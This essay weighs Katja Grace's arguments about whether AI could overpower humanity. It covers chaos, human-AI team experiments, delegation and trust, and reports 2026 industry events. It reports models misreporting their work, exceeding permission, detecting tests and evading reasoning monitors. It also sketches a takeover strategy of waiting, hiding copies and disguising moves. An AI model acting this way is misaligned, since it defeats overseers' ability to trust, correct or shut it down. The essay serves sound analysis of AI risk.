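But a machine playing chess can't do many things that are possible outside the game. It can't invent a new piece or make two moves in the time its opponent needs for one. It can't persuade the opponent's pawns to change sides, which is roughly how Cortés made up for having so few soldiers. A player who is behind in material also has few ways to catch up, while a clever person who starts out poor can earn money.

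### Where there is room to do better

Grace thinks there is probably a lot of headroom above human performance, though she says nobody has shown this for the tasks that matter.

Some tasks leave almost no room for improvement. Nobody can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe. People already get most of the available value out of many ordinary objects, too. Grace guesses that forks are 95% as good as they can be, which would mean that even the best imaginable designer could improve them by only about 5%. Other tasks are so hard that extra ability helps only a little. For some mathematical problems, the amount of computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that even an enormous computer can handle only slightly larger cases than an ordinary one.

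She expects plenty of room for improvement where people use clumsy methods, as they do in mental arithmetic, and where only thinking slows the work down. There is also room wherever the best possible performance is far better than anything yet seen. People are not good at recognising these cases in advance, as AlphaFold showed with protein structures.

The answer can also depend on what one measures. Practised people solve a Rubik's cube every time, so a machine can't be much more reliable. But a purpose-built robot has solved one in about a tenth of a second, while the fastest people need about three seconds. In a war or a financial crash, that extra speed might matter more than any gain in reliability.

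### Prediction, chaos and control

A plan to take over the world would need many predictions to come true, and some systems resist prediction however clever the forecaster is. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is wrong by δ, then after a time t the forecast is wrong by about δ × e^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the forecast horizon:

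T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of measurement accuracy, extending it much takes very large improvements in accuracy. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. If errors in a weather forecast grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every two days, λ is 0.5 per day, and the thousandfold improvement adds about 14 days. A second thousandfold improvement adds only another 14 days.

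Simulations of the real atmosphere give similar results. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), found that starting with errors ten times smaller would extend day-to-day forecasts by up to five days, compared with 4.6 days from the formula. They expected much less improvement for small features such as thunderstorms, whose errors grow faster. Intelligence can still help design better instruments and get more out of existing data, but it can't recover information that nobody measured. Grace therefore doubts that AI will forecast the weather much further ahead than people do.

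Chaos limits prediction, but an agent often doesn't need to predict far ahead if it can act. A cyclist can't say exactly how she will wobble in the next minute, but she stays upright by correcting each wobble as it comes. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system close to a regular motion. Chaos even helps with this, because small pushes have large effects. In the weather example, an error would grow by only about 13% in six hours, so someone who could measure and correct the system four times a day would keep errors small.

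Nobody can steer the weather like this, because nobody has the equipment to measure and push the atmosphere in enough places. Control requires sensors to see what is happening and some means of acting on it, both of which are affordances. An AI that already had access to a country's power stations, phones and bank accounts could correct its mistakes as it went along, but one still trying to get that access would have to rely much more on prediction.

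An AI trying to overpower humans would mostly have to predict people, who change their behaviour in response to whoever is trying to manage them. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus argues that stories of AI takeover leave out friction, the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out. The worst friction, he says, comes from other people, including those on one's own side. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle, and informants, spies and officers told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus also mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

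Elkus admits that none of this refutes the possibility of a takeover. His examples show that authority and information don't guarantee obedience, but Putin is a poor stand-in for a superintelligence, since a better judge of evidence might have noticed that Putin's sources were flattering him. Manipulating people also doesn't always require predicting what any one of them will do. A fraudster who sends a million emails needs only a few replies, and doesn't need to know who will send them. Friction is a much bigger problem for a plan that depends on particular people, such as the few officers who control a weapon.

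### What thinking cannot hurry

Economists ask how much extra output a farm gets from one more worker when the amount of land stays the same. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and asks what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful.

Amodei's list starts with the speed of the outside world. Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace, and hardware takes time to build. Some fields also lack data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps in building a bigger accelerator sooner. He also lists the laws of physics, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, and the laws and habits that restrict what anyone may do.

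How much these limits matter depends on how much of a project is spent thinking. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which people spend four thinking and six running experiments and building things. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in a day and a half, but the project still takes six years, which is only about 1.7 times faster. If thinking had taken up nine and a half of the ten years, the same machine would finish the project in about six months.

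Amodei still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because he thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around the other limits, for example by designing experiments that reveal more or by running many of them at once. His forecast requires about nine-tenths of the time that biology now takes to be avoidable. That is a bold guess, and his company has a commercial interest in AI. Yet even he rejects the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days.

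The time an AI needs for experiments and construction matters because people might notice a takeover attempt during it. Someone has to order the materials and run the laboratory, and a weapon that doesn't work the first time may give its maker away. This delay offers less protection against plans that need little new hardware. A cyberattack consists almost entirely of thought and computation, and its author can rehearse it on a private copy of the target's software. An AI could also have people carry out the slow steps, if they believed they were doing ordinary research.

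### When a small edge is enough

The problem of limited headroom doesn't seem to apply to contests, because the winner only has to be better than the loser. Grace puts contests among the tasks where AI could do much better than people. A trading firm that reacts a thousandth of a second sooner than its rivals can take nearly all of a certain kind of profit.

Small advantages also add up. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each round of a game has about an 84% chance of winning the majority of 101 rounds, and will almost always win the majority of 1,001. If a struggle for power consists of a thousand small contests, a slight advantage in each might decide the outcome.

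That calculation assumes that the better player can keep playing no matter how often she loses. Suppose instead that the loser of each round gives the winner one coin, that a player with no coins is out, and that the opponent has an unlimited supply. If the better player wins each round with probability p and starts with k coins, she eventually goes broke with probability ((1 − p)/p)^k. With a 55% chance of winning each round, she has an 18% chance of never going broke if she starts with one coin, and an 87% chance if she starts with ten. If her chance of winning each round is only 51%, starting with ten coins gives her just a 33% chance.

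In this model, starting with a few more coins can help as much as having a lot of extra skill. An AI that people would shut down after one failed attempt at taking power has only one coin. It would have good reason to wait until it was nearly certain of winning, or to look for ways to survive a failure, such as hiding copies of itself. It might also make only moves that nobody would recognise as an attempt. Its opponents could make each round harder to win by using their own AI tools, which would reduce its edge and its chances of survival.

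## Can people working with AI keep up with AI working alone?

Grace argues that people who had to resist an AI agent would have AI of their own. She calls "human level capability" a moving target, because an advanced AI system should be compared with a person using the best AI and other tools of the day. For example, an AI agent that made pictures would work much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. If people always have tools that can do what agents can, agents may never gain an overwhelming lead at important tasks, though she allows that they might.

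Grace argues that even if agents outperform people with tools, people would lose control more slowly if the gap were small. A company that loses little by keeping people in charge has little reason to hand control to agents. People could also make up for a small gap in other ways, such as subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at a disadvantage in the economy.

She lists three advantages that an agent might still have over a person with a tool:

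1. There may be no equivalent tool. It might be impossible to train a system to do certain things without producing an agent.
2. An agent knows the final goal and can choose every step to suit it. A tool that handles one part of a larger problem does not know what the whole is for.
3. People use an ability in their own heads more smoothly than they use a tool. Someone who can multiply large numbers mentally will do it more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

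Grace is unsure how much the first two matter. She thinks the third matters mainly for brief, fast and unimportant tasks. Being quick at arithmetic might save someone money on groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to find a calculator. If she is right, people with tool AI might do most advanced science, while agents would have a substantial advantage in rapid interactions with people and in fast-changing strategic situations. The last exception is large, because a struggle for control could easily be such a situation.

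A more basic difficulty is that AI agents can use tools too. A second AI might be better or faster than the person at everything the person contributes to a team, such as checking the work or choosing between suggestions. Two AIs working together would then beat a human working with an AI, even if both teams had the same tools.

People working with AI could fall behind AI working alone even if they never got worse at their part. Suppose an AI takes an hour to draft a plan, and either a person or a second AI takes an hour to check it. Both teams need two hours. If AI becomes ten times faster, the team with the person needs 66 minutes and the pair of AIs needs 12. After another tenfold improvement, the times are about 61 minutes and just over one minute. The person could speed up by letting a tool do some of the checking, but she would contribute less as she left more to it.

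### Two ways to judge a team

Researchers say a human-AI team shows human augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and human-AI synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Only synergy shows that the human still adds something, since a person who copied a better AI's answers would also achieve augmentation.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants sorted fake hotel reviews from real ones and also classified pictures of birds. The AI that advised them was equally accurate at both tasks.

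| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people with both tasks, but people improved on the AI only with the birds. Suppose the AI judges 73 of 100 hotel reviews correctly, and a person sees its answers before giving her own. The team gains a point each time she corrects one of the AI's 27 mistakes and loses a point each time she overrules a correct answer. If she overrules the AI 20 times and is right 8 times, the team scores 73 + 8 − 12 = 69. To improve on the AI, she has to be right more than half the times she overrules it. With the birds, the team got 90 out of 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes.

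Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. If they are right, human supervision works worst on the tasks where AI most outperforms people.

Grace's argument can hold without synergy, because it only requires the gap between the team and the AI to be small. With the hotel reviews, an unaided person was 18 points behind the AI, while the team was only 4 points behind. But an employer who cared only about accuracy would still have done better using the AI alone.

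### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If test scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the human-AI team scored 2.3 points lower.

On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner, human or AI, working alone (g = −0.23). The second result depended on the kind of task. Teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks was based on only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The researchers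 suggest that creative work often combines coming up with an idea, which people may be better at, with a lot of routine filling in, which AI can do.

Whether the human or the AI was better alone mattered even more. The team beat both by 0.46 when the human was better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. These figures compare different tasks, so they don't show what happens on any one task as AI improves. But if the pattern holds over time, people who now usefully correct AI on a task will make its results worse once it becomes better than they are at that task.

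A well-designed team might do better than the teams in these experiments. In more than 95% of cases, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on. The analysis also left out tasks that a person and an AI can do together but not separately, where the human contribution may be greatest.

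Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using an almost entirely new set of studies. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35.

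The shortfall was larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap so much that it may not have grown. Teams did better on both measures when people and AI divided the work, but the studies that used this approach may have differed in other ways that could explain the improvement.

If scores follow a bell curve, a shortfall of 0.35 means the better partner working alone would beat the team about 60% of the time. That gap is modest, much as Grace's argument requires. But the 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes a long time to publish, so it mostly describes people working with outdated models.

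### When people stopped helping at chess

Chess shows what can happen to a human partner as machines keep improving. In freestyle chess, players may use any computer help they like, and enthusiasts call a player and program working together a centaur. The German company ChessBase hosted eight large freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, several years after Deep Blue beat the world champion.

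In about 2008, a person with a computer could still generally beat a computer alone in a 90-minute chess game, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers*. The person could save the program time by ruling out whole sets of moves, and could compare the advice of different programs. A player who knew which opening moves the opposing program had stored could also prepare a trap.

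In chess, the advantage of people working with computers over computers alone may already have been small. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate 850 performances in freestyle chess, where people can use computers, and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the same moves as the program, but slightly less than half when ranked by the size of their mistakes.

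By 2013 some commentators thought people no longer added anything in a 90-minute chess game, according to Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on a blog run by economists. These commentators thought any change a person made in so little time was as likely to be a mistake as an improvement, but that people still helped in correspondence chess, where players can take about a day over each move. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an article promoting a 2018 collection of correspondence games, still described research into openings as a collaboration between the player and the program.

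The same may since have happened in slow chess. An anonymous contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, reported that the correspondence world championship that began in 2022 had produced 126 draws and no wins. Even if the count is right, it doesn't prove that the players contributed nothing. Today's programs may play too well for anyone to beat them, whether a person or a program chooses the moves. But if so, a person has no room left to make a difference.

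In centaur chess, the human's job once included choosing between programs, and that choice has become worthwhile again because leading programs now work in quite different ways. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes the choice, so in this case AI paired with AI has replaced AI paired with a human.

People therefore remained useful partners for about ten years after a computer beat the world champion. They stayed useful for longer in slow games than in fast ones, as we would expect from Grace's third advantage, but eventually they stopped adding value in slow games too. People may remain useful in other work for much longer, because few jobs have the fixed rules and definite results that let a program practise millions of times.

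### Programmers and laboratory novices

Trials of real work usually measure only whether AI helps people. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save them time.

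METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less. AI may have made no difference for either group, because the margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

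METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing from the trial. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

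The second trial ran into trouble because programmers who work without AI are becoming hard to find. This supports Grace's choice to compare AI agents with people who use AI, since beating a programmer who doesn't would prove little about an agent. But neither trial gave the same tasks to AI alone, so they cannot show whether the programmers still added anything.

AI helped less with work done by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, all of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They received no laboratory training beyond safety.

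Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of those without AI. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The models often gave wrong answers about materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source.

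An AI without a robot would have needed a person to do any of this. But going by this result, an AI that had to rely on untrained helpers in 2025 would usually have failed. It might have done much better with skilled helpers, and models have improved since then.

### Who does AI research?

AI research is the field that matters most for takeover, because an intelligence explosion requires AI to improve AI without waiting for people. The best data come from the companies that build the systems, but these companies have an incentive to impress investors, and outsiders can check little of what they publish.

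OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than people did. An agent may get less done in an hour than a researcher, so this does not mean that agents did three-quarters of the research.

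OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. The agents might have succeeded without the interventions, and they completed the remaining tasks, somewhat under half, without any. Hardly any of the agents' output was high-level planning. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system.

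In September 2026, Anthropic published its own measure of how much AI contributes to its research and development. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where no human is involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading". In August, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work had reached level 5. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so people were still closely directing about two-thirds of it.

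According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, so the index is a judgement about who was in charge, not a test of what Claude could do alone. The growth in six months is still striking, even if the exact percentages are unreliable.

People also do very little of the checking. About 30,000 agents were working at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors examined their actions and flagged roughly 100,000 records a week, and about 50 of those reached a person. No one could read everything that so many agents produce, so the company already relies on AI to supervise AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of computer code had also become the step that held everything else up, as in the example of the plan that a person had to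 check.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that outside researchers at METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times, with a margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8, and says METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Staff used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. METR warned that its measure favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers cannot check much of the conclusion.

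In informal polls, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Even if that is true of their own tasks, the company as a whole might speed up less, because the work that AI does not speed up, including whatever people still do, limits its overall pace, as slow experiments do.

### Research without a human partner

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) directly tested AI working alone by giving agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet made public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, further computing power for experiments and full internet access to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

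The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 from the reviewers. The agents had understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half the money and stopped with hours left.

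The experiment also tested a form of AI paired with AI, because the researchers told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, these AI reviewers never recommended accepting a paper, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same unpromising approach. Good criticism was not enough, because the agents still had to recognise that they should start again.

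Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, though they published the reviews so others could check them. The main experiments used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Both companies have since released stronger models.

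The agents' weakness was also specific to open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed score to improve, such as training a small language model more efficiently. An agent that can measure its progress can try thousands of variations and keep what works, but it has much more trouble when it has to decide what would count as an answer.

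### What is left for the human partner

Scientists mostly keep a similar part of the work for themselves. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes Anthropic's analysis of 207,000 research sessions with Claude in August and September 2026. The analysis compares what scientists used Claude for with how they spend their working time.

| Kind of work | Share of scientists' time | Share of sessions with Claude |
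|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communicating | 16% | 32% |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

The last column leaves out sessions with Claude's coding agent, where ideas and hypotheses made up an even smaller share, 2.1%. These are the company's own figures, and they show what scientists chose to hand over, not what Claude could have done. Some scientists may keep the hypotheses for themselves because they enjoy that part. But the choices fit the other evidence. A human partner still helps with deciding which question is worth asking, noticing that a project has gone wrong, and working with physical materials. People also help when they know a task better than the AI does, because they can spot its mistakes.

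The share of work in which a human partner improves on AI alone appears to be shrinking, and quickly in software. Within about a year, programmers went from losing time when they used AI to probably saving it. AI has improved even faster at checking other people's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI could rerun a published computer-based study and confirm its results about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later it had nearly mastered the test. There is no comparable evidence of how quickly AI is improving at choosing research questions, because two rejected papers give only a starting point.

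The work left to people may also become more important as it shrinks. OpenAI points out that the tasks hardest to automate take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the main limit on progress. A person who does 5% of a project can still delay or stop all of it. This gives people some control, but it also gives a company racing its competitors a strong reason to automate that last 5%.

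Grace's argument is therefore most convincing for work that is slow, open-ended or physical, where people with AI still achieve more than AI alone. In fast contests with a clear measure of success, people would have to let their AI act without them or accept losing more often. They may still prefer to keep a person in charge, which would have reduced accuracy only slightly in most of the experiments. The disadvantage would be far greater in a conflict where one side had to wait an hour for a decision that the other made in a minute.

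The distinction between a person using a tool and an agent is also less clear than it was when Grace wrote in 2022. The best assistants available to researchers in 2026 are agents that choose their own steps for hours at a time while a person sets the goal. This narrows the gap she was concerned about, since people can use much of what makes agents effective. It also means that a human-AI team can keep up with a hostile agent only if the team's own agent is working toward the team's goals.

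## Does AI need people's trust, or can it do without?

People who rely on an AI agent need to know whether it is working towards their goals or its own. Grace thinks AI systems will often miss out on jobs and authority because people can't tell. She calls them "intrinsically untrustworthy" as employees, since nobody understands them well enough to be sure what they value or what they will do.

### The price of uncertainty

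A slightly misaligned system is worth less to an employer because it does the job less well. For example, an AI whose goal is to make its reports look accurate will write worse reports than one whose goal is to make them accurate. Even a perfectly aligned system is less useful if nobody can verify that it is aligned, because its employer has to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Similarly, people hesitate to leave their house keys with a stranger, even an honest one, because they can't tell whether the stranger is honest.

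Grace doesn't put this into mathematical form, but the second part amounts to a simple inequality. Suppose that:

- **G** is what an employer gains by giving a task to an AI instead of to the best alternative.
- **p** is the probability that the AI behaves harmfully while doing it.
- **L** is the loss if it does.

On average, the employer benefits from delegating the task only if

G > p × L

which means that p has to be less than G/L. If the AI would add 2% to the value of a task, and harmful behaviour would cost 50 times that value, then p has to be below 0.02/50, or 0.04%. A company with a $1,000 bookkeeping job, for instance, would be risking $50,000 to gain $20. That makes sense only if the AI causes such a loss less than once in 2,500 jobs.

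The gain, G, depends on how good the alternative is. If a person using tool AI can do the job almost as well as an agent, G is small and even slight doubt rules the agent out. If an agent would double the value of the work, the employer can accept a p of up to 2%. Grace therefore expects trust to matter most where agents are only a little better than people with tools. She admits that some systems may be so useful that people will use them despite the risk.

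An employer could try to measure p by giving the AI n trial jobs. If p were exactly at the threshold of 0.04%, the chance that the AI would behave well in all of them would be (1 − 0.0004)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 7,500. After that many trials without harm, the employer could be fairly confident that p was below the threshold. Thousands of trials are easy to run with software, but the result means little if the AI behaves differently when it knows people are testing it, because a misaligned system might then pass all 7,500 and do harm later.

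The company can also check the AI's work, which partly replaces trust. Suppose checks cost 0.5% of the task's value and catch nine out of ten harmful actions before they do damage. The net gain drops to 1.5%, but the expected loss drops by 90%, so the company can accept a p of up to 0.3%. Good monitoring can therefore make an agent worth using even if nobody trusts it very much.

The inequality also assumes that the employer bears the whole loss. If the employer bears only a tenth of it and strangers bear the rest, the employer will accept a p of 0.4%, ten times what is worthwhile for everyone together. Grace similarly expects businesses to use AI that acts more independently than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

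Average results are a poor guide when nobody could recover from a loss. A company can survive an occasional $50,000 mistake if it saves enough on its other jobs, but people who permanently lost control of their future would have no later gains to make up for it.

### What people say and what companies do

Surveys show that many people are uneasy about AI, though few ask whether people would give it any authority. One of the largest recent surveys, by the Pew Research Center, covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. According to IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?*, it asked how people felt about AI's growing presence in daily life. A median of 37% were more concerned than excited, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, adds that people were pessimistic about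 AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality.

People can be concerned about AI and still trust it. Someone may fear for her job because she trusts AI to do it well. People can also be worried and hopeful at once, which may be why optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries in Diego-Rosell's (2026) report for the polling company Gallup, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*. Trust varied widely, and worry was high in Western countries.

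The Edelman Trust Barometer, a long-running international survey, measures trust more directly. Realtid's *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* reports that global trust in AI fell from 61% in 2019 to 49% in the latest edition. Only 32% of people in the United States and 36% in Britain said they trusted AI, compared with 76% to 77% in India and Nigeria. These differences could matter more than the average, because an AI that needed people's cooperation wouldn't need it everywhere.

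Pew also asked 13,696 adults in 12 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) gives a median of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. The answers depended a good deal on whether people liked the country in question. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. Few of them can have studied Chinese AI law, so much of the trust seems to have come from general goodwill. If people judge AI systems the same way, a likeable system could gain their trust largely regardless of its goals.

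In September 2026 the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that between 45% and 51% in each country wanted to pause development of more powerful AI, while 31% to 40% wanted it to continue. Between 55% and 65% thought there was at least a moderate risk of AI wiping out humanity.

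Companies have nevertheless handed a lot of work over to AI. Anthropic, for example, lets Claude lead about a quarter of its AI research and development and leaves most of the monitoring to software, though its staff know the systems far better than the public does.

The people who answered these surveys had no say in that decision. They can influence AI companies through elections, laws and what they buy, but these work slowly. To gain authority over AI research, an AI system would need the trust of a few employers, who gain the most from delegating and could leave other people to bear much of any loss.

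### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

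Both faults make delegation less worthwhile. If an agent goes beyond its instructions, its employer can't limit the possible loss by limiting the task. If it also misreports its work, the employer has to check everything, which uses up the time the agent was supposed to save.

According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from being lazy when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Employers face a similar choice, and Grace suggests that they would often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who look for unexpected ways to help the company.

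This case illustrates Grace's argument, because a company with a strong commercial reason to release a more capable system kept it from customers when it could not rely on the system's behaviour. But OpenAI was judging its own model by its own tests, and it was deciding only whether to release the model publicly. Mint points out that many of the known security incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release. A developer has to run a model before it can decide whether to trust it, so the most capable systems may be in use inside a company well before customers can choose whether to use them.

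Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about seven weeks later. In OpenAI's safety assessment, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the last version released to the public. However, it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. That sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, but the assessment compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so we can't tell how much OpenAI had improved on the version it shelved.

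The same assessment found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings make the absence of observed misbehavior less reassuring. thezvi accepts that monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions still caught specific attempts at sabotage or escape, but doubts that this will last. Customers got a more capable model, but the evidence for trusting it became harder to interpret.

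### Competition lowers the bar

A company that refuses to delegate may lose business to one that does. Suppose that loss is worth 10% of the task's value. Delegating avoids the loss and still brings the original 2% gain, so the highest p the company can accept rises from 0.04% to 0.24%. It will take six times the risk, though it has learned nothing new about the AI. If its rival's system could cause the same disaster, refusing to delegate also protects the company less, because the disaster might happen anyway.

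AI developers are under this kind of pressure. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing intensely for business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a few days before Anthropic was due to go public.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes commercial sense because a company that is level with its rivals could lose far more by pausing than one with a long lead, but a rival's progress doesn't make anyone's safeguards more adequate.

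Governments and voters feel the same pressure. Irtafax reports that 44% of Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 wanted to pause the development of the most advanced models, while 40% wanted to continue. Yet nearly half also thought the United States should stay ahead of other countries even if that meant taking risks. The pressure would be stronger in a war, because a government that expected to lose without AI would have little to gain from caution.

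Competition could also give AI control without anyone deciding to trust it with much. Dwarkesh Patel expects automated companies to outcompete all others through ordinary business, which he finds more plausible than one AI outwitting the world. Customers would only have to trust these companies to deliver the goods. Each purchase would be sensible, but together they could move much of the economy into companies that no outsider understood.

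Companies can escape some of this pressure if they all accept the same limits, because then none of them loses business by being careful. In September 2026, Dario Amodei said the industry needed to slow down and let outsiders evaluate its models, and CBS News reports that Sam Altman endorsed the idea. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that 22 company scientists, academics and other experts also asked governments to put auditors in leading AI companies and set concrete safety requirements. Others objected that restrictions would let China get ahead, which is the same competitive problem between countries. Donald Trump dismissed the calls for stronger guardrails.

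### Can an AI win trust it doesn't deserve?

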